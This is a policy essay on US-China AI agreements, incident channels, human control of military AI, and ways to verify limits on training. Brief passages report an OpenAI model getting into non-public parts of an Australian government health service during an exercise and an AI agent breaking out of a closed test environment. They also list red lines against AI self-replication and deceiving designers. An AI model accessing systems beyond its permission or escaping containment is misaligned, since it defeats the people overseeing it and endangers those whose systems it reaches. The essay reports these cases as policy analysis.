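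Cheating might also matter more with AI. A few hidden missiles would not have let either superpower win a nuclear war, because the other had thousands. If a secret AI project could give its owner lasting dominance, the loss from being cheated might be 990 rather than 40, and a state hoping to gain 10 from an agreement would need to be 99% sure that its rival would comply. If a short lead in AI matters less than that, the state could accept an agreement with less confidence.

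These objections apply mainly to limits on AI itself. Two governments can set up a hotline or agree to report accidents without counting models or controlling every developer. For dealings with China, RAND recommends favouring topics such as incident reporting and risk management over technical help with safety, because such help might also make Chinese AI more capable.

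## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk regularly about AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to an American official, they had also agreed that people must be involved in major military actions. The agreements don't limit how powerful an AI system either country may build or provide for inspections. They resemble the Cold War hotline more than the treaties that cut missiles, because neither side would lose much if the other cheated.

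### From Woodside to Lima

On 15 November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, and they restored military contacts that China had cut off the year before. Neither government announced the joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear control that press reports had predicted.

Officials held the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024). But the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

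The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department sent technology specialists, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for Beijing, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once seen climate talks. Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. A government that values talks mainly as a sign of good relations may stop them when relations go bad, which is when they are most useful for managing risk.

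That August the two governments agreed to hold a second round and to arrange a video call between regional military commanders, according to the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The commanders spoke within two weeks, but the second round on AI never happened. Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to how the American side had staffed it, an arrangement that did not survive the change of president in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026, Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

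Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the pledge. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, so only China's commitment was new.

Like the earlier American promise, the pledge leaves both countries free to use AI in the work that leads up to a launch decision. It probably changed little, because neither leader seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision, but this also makes the pledge easier to believe. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has since proposed extending the pledge to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

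### Beijing, May 2026

In mid-May 2026, Trump made the first visit to Beijing by an American president since 2017. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

Two days later, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it. In effect, they had agreed to resume the dialogue the two countries had started in Geneva. Guo's statement, carried by China's state news agency in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026), gave no date or agenda for the talks and didn't name anyone to lead them. It also didn't mention weapons, incidents or limits on AI.

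They did so during a month of tension between the two countries. Shortly before the summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

### Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng prepared the next step on 20 September, when they discussed AI during trade talks in New York (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent concentrated on creating a channel for incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results.

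The table compares their lines on AI. The American wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
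| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both countries will use "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

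The two texts match closely enough to show that officials negotiated the wording. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, but the difference in names could matter because superintelligence usually means something much narrower than AI. If an ordinary commercial model broke into a power company's computers, a Chinese official would have no doubt that it was an AI incident, while an American official could argue about whether it was an SI incident.

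The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", so it was still unfinished when the leaders left Washington. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

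According to Xinhua, Guo repeated on 28 September that China was ready to keep talking to the United States about AI, but he also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing it. The US government has shown no enthusiasm for giving the UN that role.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

By late October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The two leaders met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

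Bessent described the understanding between the two presidents on CNBC the next day. He said people should always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He listed this among the main achievements of the trip, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, is noticeably different:

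| | Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| People in military decisions | The presidents agreed on it | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Not mentioned | Xi said the two countries should ensure it |
| AI safety risks | "Dangerous" Chinese models, against which an American lead is the best defence | Xi called for more communication and coordination |
| Next step on AI | None given | None given |

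The Chinese readout reports Xi's appeal to keep AI "under human control" but no agreement about it. This doesn't contradict Bessent, because the appeal could easily include weapons and Chinese summaries often leave out things that the other side wants to publicise. But until Beijing confirms the military pledge or the two governments publish a text, it is safer to describe it as an agreement that the United States says exists.

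The scope of the Shenzhen pledge is also uncertain, because Bessent described it in three ways. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target. "Major military actions" and his later wording, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", probably would not. Under the last wording, a general could approve an invasion and leave every later attack to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, since a person who approves a machine's choice within seconds is involved in it without necessarily controlling it. The Shenzhen pledge covers far more weapons than the Lima statement, which is clearer and was published by both governments.

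BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement, quoting Trump as telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence, though they "didn't get into the definition". The phrase appears neither in the Chinese readout nor in Reuters' account of Bessent's interview, so the report needs better confirmation. Even if the quotation is accurate, it describes a shared opinion about undefined guardrails, which doesn't oblige either country to act.

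### Cooperation and rivalry in the same week

In Shenzhen, Trump also argued against regulation, warning that it could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department announced its latest chip controls. The United States was also working with friendly countries to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI through Pax Silica, a group it had launched in December 2025 without China.

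Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do" with the pledge on military operations, and he has a point. Two countries can compete to build the best AI and both want a person to approve an attack, just as the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they installed their hotline.

The same reasoning may explain why the agreements go no further. Neither country has to slow down to report an accident or keep a general in charge. A limit on training powerful models would affect the competition directly, and Trump has refused to consider one. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they attach to AI in their competition makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together".

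The United States announced the chip rule three days before the summit, which suggests that it did not fear losing its new AI dialogue with China. China received Trump anyway, which may mean that it values the dialogue too. In 2022 China had broken off climate talks and military contacts over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so the relationship was evidently more resilient in November 2026. It is too early to know whether that will last. The two leaders' truce on tariffs runs out in January 2027, and they will probably have to settle its future when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

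### What the agreements leave open

In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patient records. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), an article on the new incident channel, mentions the case. The case shows how much the two governments still have to decide, including how they would handle a similar intrusion into a Chinese ministry's computers.

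Somebody would first have to decide whether this was an incident. The governments have published no threshold, such as a level of damage or a type of system affected. A low threshold would produce too many alerts, while a high one might exclude early signs of something worse. A company might learn of the problem days before its government did, and the published texts don't require companies to report anything.

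Next, someone would have to send the message, and someone in Beijing would have to receive it. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel. Bessent has led the American side so far, but the Treasury is not an obvious place to analyse a runaway AI model at short notice. If the channel depends on him and a few aides, it could disappear as easily as the Geneva talks did.

The governments also have not said what should happen after an alert. The recipient might want to know which model was responsible, how to recognise it and how to stop it. The sender might refuse to answer because doing so would reveal how its best AI works. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack if the two countries lack shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond.

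An alert would not remove that danger, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also claim the intrusion was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the United States would send an alert after 80% of accidents and a false one after 20% of attacks, receiving an alert should raise the probability they assign to an accident from 50% to 80%. If it would send a false alert after 60% of attacks, that probability should rise only to 57%. An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, or if it includes the means to stop the intrusion, since an attacker would be reluctant to do either.

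Neither government has explained how anyone would check that the pledges on human control are being kept. An outsider watching a drone attack can't tell whether a person approved it, and an army could change the software quickly. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had said how the military pledge would work in practice.

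It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The Korea Times had interpreted the American promise of an exchange "by November" as referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. The leaders discussed AI there, but neither the Chinese readout nor the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions a meeting of specialists. If the leaders' conversation was the November round, the specialists who would have to write the definitions and answer the alerts may not have met.

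That would disappoint even experts who had deliberately kept their hopes low. At a Brookings event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wanted the November round to produce a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought both were feasible. He suggested starting by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of first negotiating exactly what each side must disclose.

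### Why earlier calls went unanswered

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. For hours after the collision, American diplomats and officers could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls, even though the two countries' presidents had had a hotline since 1998.

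The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own line in 2008, but it did not ensure that they would talk in a crisis. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, complained that the hotline had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders and meetings on safety at sea. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down the stray Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

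Analysts usually give three explanations:

- *Authority.* A Chinese officer can't safely discuss a crisis with Americans until the Communist Party's leaders have decided what to say. The line may work perfectly while nobody at the Chinese end has permission to speak.
- *Leverage.* Beijing treats military talks as something that good behaviour earns, so it withholds them to show anger. After the balloon incident, its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.
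- *Deterrence.* American ships and planes operate close to China, and Chinese officials suspect that better crisis communication would mainly make it safer for them to continue. Some uncertainty about what China might do could persuade them to stay away.

The United States has sometimes contributed to the problem. In 2023 it kept sanctions on General Li Shangfu after he became China's defence minister, and China cited the sanctions when it refused a meeting between him and the American defence secretary.

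China does sometimes answer American calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Milley assured him that none was coming, and called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Both times, the Americans were offering reassurance and China had something to gain from listening. When China didn't answer in 2001 and 2023, it expected a complaint or a demand and had not yet decided how to respond.

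This record led a writer in China-US Focus to call an AI incident hotline "of questionable value". That is fair if the hotline is just another telephone line between senior officials. A runaway AI system could also leave much less time to respond than a damaged aircraft. If a harmful program has infected 100 computers and that number doubles every two hours, it will reach 6,400 if a call goes unanswered for 12 hours.

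But an AI alert could require less of its recipient than a call about a military collision. An officer asked to explain a collision needs instructions from the leadership, while a technician who receives a description of a harmful program can start blocking it. The two governments could use written messages and have technical teams monitor the channel day and night, with standing permission to confirm receipt without discussing blame. They could also test the channel every week, so that each side would notice if the other stopped responding and a message would not itself cause alarm.

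Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that the two countries can sustain such talks when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime meetings, among others, in 2022, and they did not resume until April 2024. Good design can help get a message answered during an ordinary accident, but it probably can't stop either government from closing the channel.

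### Unofficial talks

Scientists and former officials from the two countries have gone further than their governments, largely because nothing they agree to is binding. They meet unofficially, in what diplomats call *Track II* dialogues. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and security since 2019, and its participants have worked on a glossary of shared terms. This work was useful because the governments now disagree about what to call the technology.

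The boldest statements have come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, take steps to unduly increase its power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers about its abilities. In Venice that September, the group urged governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

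The proposals on emergencies resemble the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on two years later. There is no public evidence that the scientists' work led to the channel, and after a run of widely reported AI incidents the officials could easily have thought of it themselves. But the red lines would give the two governments a starting point for deciding what to report. A model copying itself to outside computers without permission is a more precise trigger than a "serious incident", and experts from both countries have already accepted it as a danger.

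Track II talks also continued while the official dialogue was suspended. In October 2025, former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy and agreed on a text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Contacts like these keep some people in each country familiar with the other's concerns, so official talks don't have to start from nothing.

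The scientists' work can't replace official talks, however. A professor who learns that a model has escaped has no power to make a company shut it down, and a Chinese scientist who shared the details with Americans might break the law. Chan said at the Brookings event that approval from the top in Beijing tells Chinese officials and experts that they are allowed to engage. The September agreement gave them that approval, and the scientists' work is most likely to be useful if the two governments now ask the scientists to help define what an incident is.

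## What reconciliation would change

American and Chinese leaders who wanted to make AI less dangerous could aim for agreements of three very different sizes:

- *Shared red lines and crisis contact.* Each government promises not to do a few specific things, such as letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and keeps a channel open for emergencies. What the two countries have agreed so far is of this kind.
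- *Verified limits on AI development.* Each restricts how its companies build the most powerful systems, and lets the other check.
- *A political settlement.* The two countries stop expecting to fight each other. Only this deserves to be called reconciliation.

| | Red lines and contact | Verified limits | Political settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity | Little change | Little change at first | Falls |
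| Fear of a rival's lead | Little change | Falls while the checks work | Falls, because a lead is less threatening |
| Sponsorship of proxies | No change | No change | Falls, except for Russia's |
| Secrecy about biology | Little change | Little change | May fall |
| What the United States gives up | Some information about its AI accidents | Secrecy in its data centres and the freedom to extend its lead | Probably its chip controls and part of its military role around Taiwan |
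| What China gives up | Some information about its AI accidents | Secrecy in its data centres and the chance to catch up by surprise | The threat to take Taiwan by force |

Contact between the two governments during a crisis makes it less likely that one side will mistake an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow companies' AI development. Verified limits on AI address the fear that drives the race, but they do little about biological weapons because chip inspections don't cover virology laboratories. A political settlement affects the motives for competing, but it doesn't guarantee that the risks will fall. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew during détente, and friendship between Washington and Beijing would not end Russia's war in Ukraine.

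The bigger agreements would also take longer. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the one-sentence 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Hardly anyone disagreed with the pledge, but China is wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere.

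### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Suppose the two countries ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, the level above which Biden's 2023 order made companies report to the government. The largest models have already passed that level, so a real limit would have to be higher. A chip as fast as Nvidia's H200 might manage 400 trillion useful calculations a second in a long training run, so 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ in about a month.

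The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause with checks of this kind, called Plan A, which Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises and tests. Checking would probably go as follows:

1. *Declaring data centres.* Each government lists its large data centres, with their owners and the number of chips in each. If the other side later finds a large site that isn't on the list, that is a violation whatever the owner was doing there.
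2. *Counting chips.* Inspectors compare the chips they find with the manufacturers' records. This is feasible because few factories can make the best chips. If the factories made a million and inspectors find 980,000, someone has to account for the other 20,000.
3. *Inspecting sites.* Inspectors check serial numbers, electricity meters and cables. Training a very large model requires fast connections among thousands of chips, so the wiring shows what a site could do.
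4. *Sampling workloads.* Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would rerun a short stretch of the developer's recorded training and see whether it produced the same snapshot. If 2% of the chips were working on a banned model, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them.
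5. *National intelligence.* Each side uses satellites, purchase records and informers to look for sites that the other has not declared. With its cooling, a site with 100,000 chips needs around 140 megawatts, enough for a small city.

The countries could test these methods before signing an agreement. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) suggests learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI version could start with one data centre in each country and an unimportant model.

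### Where the checks fail

Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. If the 20,000 missing chips were all at one hidden site, they could perform 10²⁶ calculations in about five months. They would need about 28 megawatts of power, as much as a large factory might use. China's own chip industry makes chips harder to count, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's records.

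Better algorithms weaken the limit whether or not anyone hides anything. If every year they halve the computing needed to train a given model, after two years the hidden site could train an equally capable model in about five weeks. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but it would gradually extend to ordinary businesses, which would be much harder to inspect.

Limits on model size would also leave a gap for small models. A developer can train one cheaply on a large model's answers, and some specialised biological models never needed much computing. An agreement could restrict what models learn as well as their size. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of capping code at 5% of the training data and requiring the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research. Inspectors could classify the data and run the tests. According to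 the paper, however, nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's abilities, so a low score may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompts.

Even with these weaknesses, inspection can delay a secret project and make it smaller and more expensive, though it can't rule one out. Whether that is enough depends on how much one side could gain by cheating before the other reacts.

### How long a verified pause could last

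In Gan's model, the leading country is six months ahead, and about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses alone for a year and works on safety, it falls to 29%, and if both pause for a year, it falls to 27%. The second country's restraint hardly helps in that first year, but it lets the pause continue, because a leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead. A joint pause of two years lowers the risk to 7%, and one of three years lowers it to 2.3%.

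These low figures depend on the generous assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because it then protects everyone. If the other country carries on and remains dangerous, a two-year joint pause still leaves a 79% risk. Gan takes the underlying risk from a scenario, so the comparisons are more informative than the percentages.

Each country would still like to advance in secret. In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, and the victim then restarts its own programme, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. A modest chance of detection can therefore deter a calculating government from cheating. But it is a poor safeguard against a reckless government, which would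 succeed about two times in three if it cheated anyway.

The agreement also gets harder to keep over time. Both countries go on adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up sooner. It needs 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year of compliance and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors have to find violations faster and faster, which costs more. After 18.9 months, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Other assumptions move that date:

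- If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, it can't start.
- If a country needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the limit falls to month 10.9.
- If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the limit rises to month 25.5.
- If the follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement is then possible unless monitoring gets cheaper.

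Plan A's pause would last five years, from 2035 to 2040, far beyond any of these dates. An agreement that also limited the number of chips would delay them, though it would hold back ordinary uses of AI too.

Gan's monitoring cost also leaves out the danger of letting a rival's inspectors see how a country's best systems work; it includes only money and effort. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. If that danger is large, the true limits are shorter than these.

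The last result in the list is awkward for both governments, because a large American advantage in chips makes an agreement easier to police but gives China less reason to accept one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it in second place permanently, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get an agreement. Gan's model supports the first claim. If the follower expects 45% of the eventual power instead of half, it gains less from the pause, and the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. Threatening trade restrictions is riskier, since it might get China to sign but also make it more eager to cheat.

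Enmity enters the model through the value that each country puts on controlling the future, over and above surviving. Gan sets this at 4, against 1 for survival, and no evidence supports any particular figure. Putting other values into his formulas gives a rough idea of what friendlier relations would do:

| Value of control | Warning time the agreement needs | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
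| 6 | 8.6 months | About 12 months |
| 4 | 6.9 months | 18.9 months |
| 3 | 4.6 months | About 30 months |
| 2 | None | No limit, because cheating no longer pays |

Less enmity can therefore substitute for more inspection. This is the best theoretical case for reconciliation, and it doesn't require the two countries to become allies, since at a value of 2 each still cares more about control than about anything else it would gain by surviving. But both would have to change, because if only one did, the other would still want to cheat, and neither can see what the other really values.

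### Choosing something to measure

A limit on computing power doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, so some people at the leading labs want to limit models' measured performance instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported in November that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of what comes next are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

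Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, although this helped competitors see where the company stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The commentator doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because so much progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

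On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab must show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wanted shared rules so that careful labs would not fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, and that OpenAI responded by suspending work on its strongest models for a time, which the company said had carried "a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

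Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures in return, but saw three problems. The measure covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples from OpenAI's older models:

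| Model | Text prediction | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on text prediction would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could easily stay under the limit by worsening its model's score without weakening the model. His third is that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

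Both companies are American, and neither proposal binds China. But the disagreement would matter even more between governments, which would have stronger reasons to manipulate a score. A state trying to look weaker than it is could degrade the model it shows to inspectors and keep a better copy. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the training, so hidden sites would again be a problem. A measured limit would usefully supplement chip counts but not replace them.

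### Proposals for going further

Rendall and colleagues describe plans for controlling superintelligence that range from a worldwide moratorium to an international agency or a single international project. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected, is a precedent for the single project. It would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear work.

A 2025 essay in the South China Morning Post proposes a conditional treaty between the United States and China. It would restrict only models that came too close to causing a global catastrophe, such as a loss of control. An international network of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would decide which models met that condition, and governments would enforce its decisions by controlling access to computing power. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous could all sign the treaty,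 because it would restrict little if the danger never came. But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, and the parties would have to stop just when the next model looked most valuable. The essay also assumes, without giving a reason, that the rest of the world will follow if the two countries lead.

Goldstein and Salib think a treaty to hold AI back would fail because AI, unlike a missile, is expected to cure diseases and make countries rich. They propose a joint laboratory that would give both countries these benefits at the same time. It would merge a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI with DeepSeek, and hire the best researchers from both countries. Each government would get its own version of every model. But if either government suspected that a secret project had overtaken the laboratory, the race would start again, and each side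 would already have learned what the other knew.

The joint laboratory, which sounds like a technical arrangement, also shows how these levels can get mixed up. It would require Washington to share its best AI, and roughly half the computing power for running it, with its main military rival. Two governments willing to do that would already be close to a settlement.

The American writer Robert Wright argues for friendlier relations in NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* (July 2026). He accepts that the two countries could make narrow agreements while remaining hostile, but he doesn't think these would keep anyone safe for long. Dangers from AI cross borders easily, so he expects governments to need ever more detailed coordination. He thinks deep economic, cultural and scientific ties would help by producing "organic transparency", because researchers and companies that work together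 notice things official inspectors might miss.

The idea is plausible, and it fits the history of secret weapons programmes, which defectors have often exposed when inspectors could not. But it doesn't include a way to begin, since governments restrict such ties for fear of spying. The United States and China also became rivals despite their deep economic and scientific ties in the 2000s.

Wright's view gets support even from Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for his hard line on China. Harris has said that the United States will eventually need either a verifiable treaty, which he thinks would be very hard to get, or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning sabotage and other hostile acts short of open war. His argument doesn't depend on the two countries being friendly. He wants the American government to take time to check dangerous models before release, and he doesn't want China to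 gain from the delay.

Brundage and Werner think narrow deals are enough. They expect China to have very powerful AI eventually, whatever the United States does, and they want Washington to compete hard while cooperating against shared dangers. They think Trump's style could help, because a president less interested in defending a liberal world order has fewer quarrels with Beijing to settle before making a deal. Sullivan, a Democrat, takes a similar position, though he thinks AI will be harder to manage than nuclear weapons, partly because some threats come from neither state and experts disagree about how powerful AI will become.

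Both camps would start with talks on incidents and dangerous uses. They disagree about what happens when a narrow agreement comes under strain, for example when one side's inspectors ask to see a site that the other says is military. Supporters of narrow deals expect mutual interest to keep both sides in the agreement, while Wright expects it to fail unless the countries have come to trust each other more generally.

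### Objections to reconciliation

Americans who doubt China's good faith have reason to worry that better relations would make cheating easier. Governments that no longer expect a war spend less on watching for one, and the Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale while its relations with Washington were improving. But that treaty had no inspectors, which is an argument for adding them rather than for refusing to negotiate. China can also already run a secret AI project, and without an agreement nobody has the right to look for it. Both points support verified limits more than they support a settlement that relies on goodwill.

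Taiwan is the hardest problem. Washington could make war with China much less likely if it stopped arming the island and announced that it wouldn't defend it. But that would leave more than 23 million people exposed to a government that most of them don't want to live under. It might also lead Japan or South Korea to build nuclear weapons.

A settlement could instead postpone the question of Taiwan's status. The United States could repeat that it doesn't support Taiwanese independence, China could hold fewer military exercises around the island, and both could avoid setting deadlines. They did something like this in 1972, and it worked for decades. But postponement leaves the most likely cause of a war in place, so it amounts to détente rather than full reconciliation. Full reconciliation seems to require either an American withdrawal, which Taiwan would reject, or a Chinese promise never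 to use force, which Beijing has always refused to make. That is a strong reason to doubt reconciliation will come soon.

Better relations might also mean accepting repression. Brundage and Werner advise the United States to reassure Beijing that it doesn't want to destabilise the Communist Party's rule, because a government that fears for its survival may take extreme risks with AI. A Uyghur or a dissident from Hong Kong might reasonably feel that this reassurance sacrifices their interests. But a country can promise not to overthrow a government and still criticise what it does. In the 1975 Helsinki agreement, Western countries accepted Europe's existing borders and the Soviet bloc promised to respect human rights. Dissidents then used that promise to challenge their own governments.

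This reply is much weaker for the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib would adapt one version of each model to China's political values, which would presumably involve censorship, and American researchers would help build that version.

Other countries have a different complaint. If the United States and China controlled the best AI and agreed not to compete, they could dictate terms to everyone else, and nobody could play one off against the other. Supporters can answer that a catastrophe would kill Indians and Brazilians too, and that an agreement could include international inspections and a promise to share the benefits. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain, but the nuclear powers have kept their own weapons for more than half a century. Closer cooperation also increases the danger, since a joint monopoly on superintelligence could give the two countries a great deal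 of power over others, which a hotline would not.

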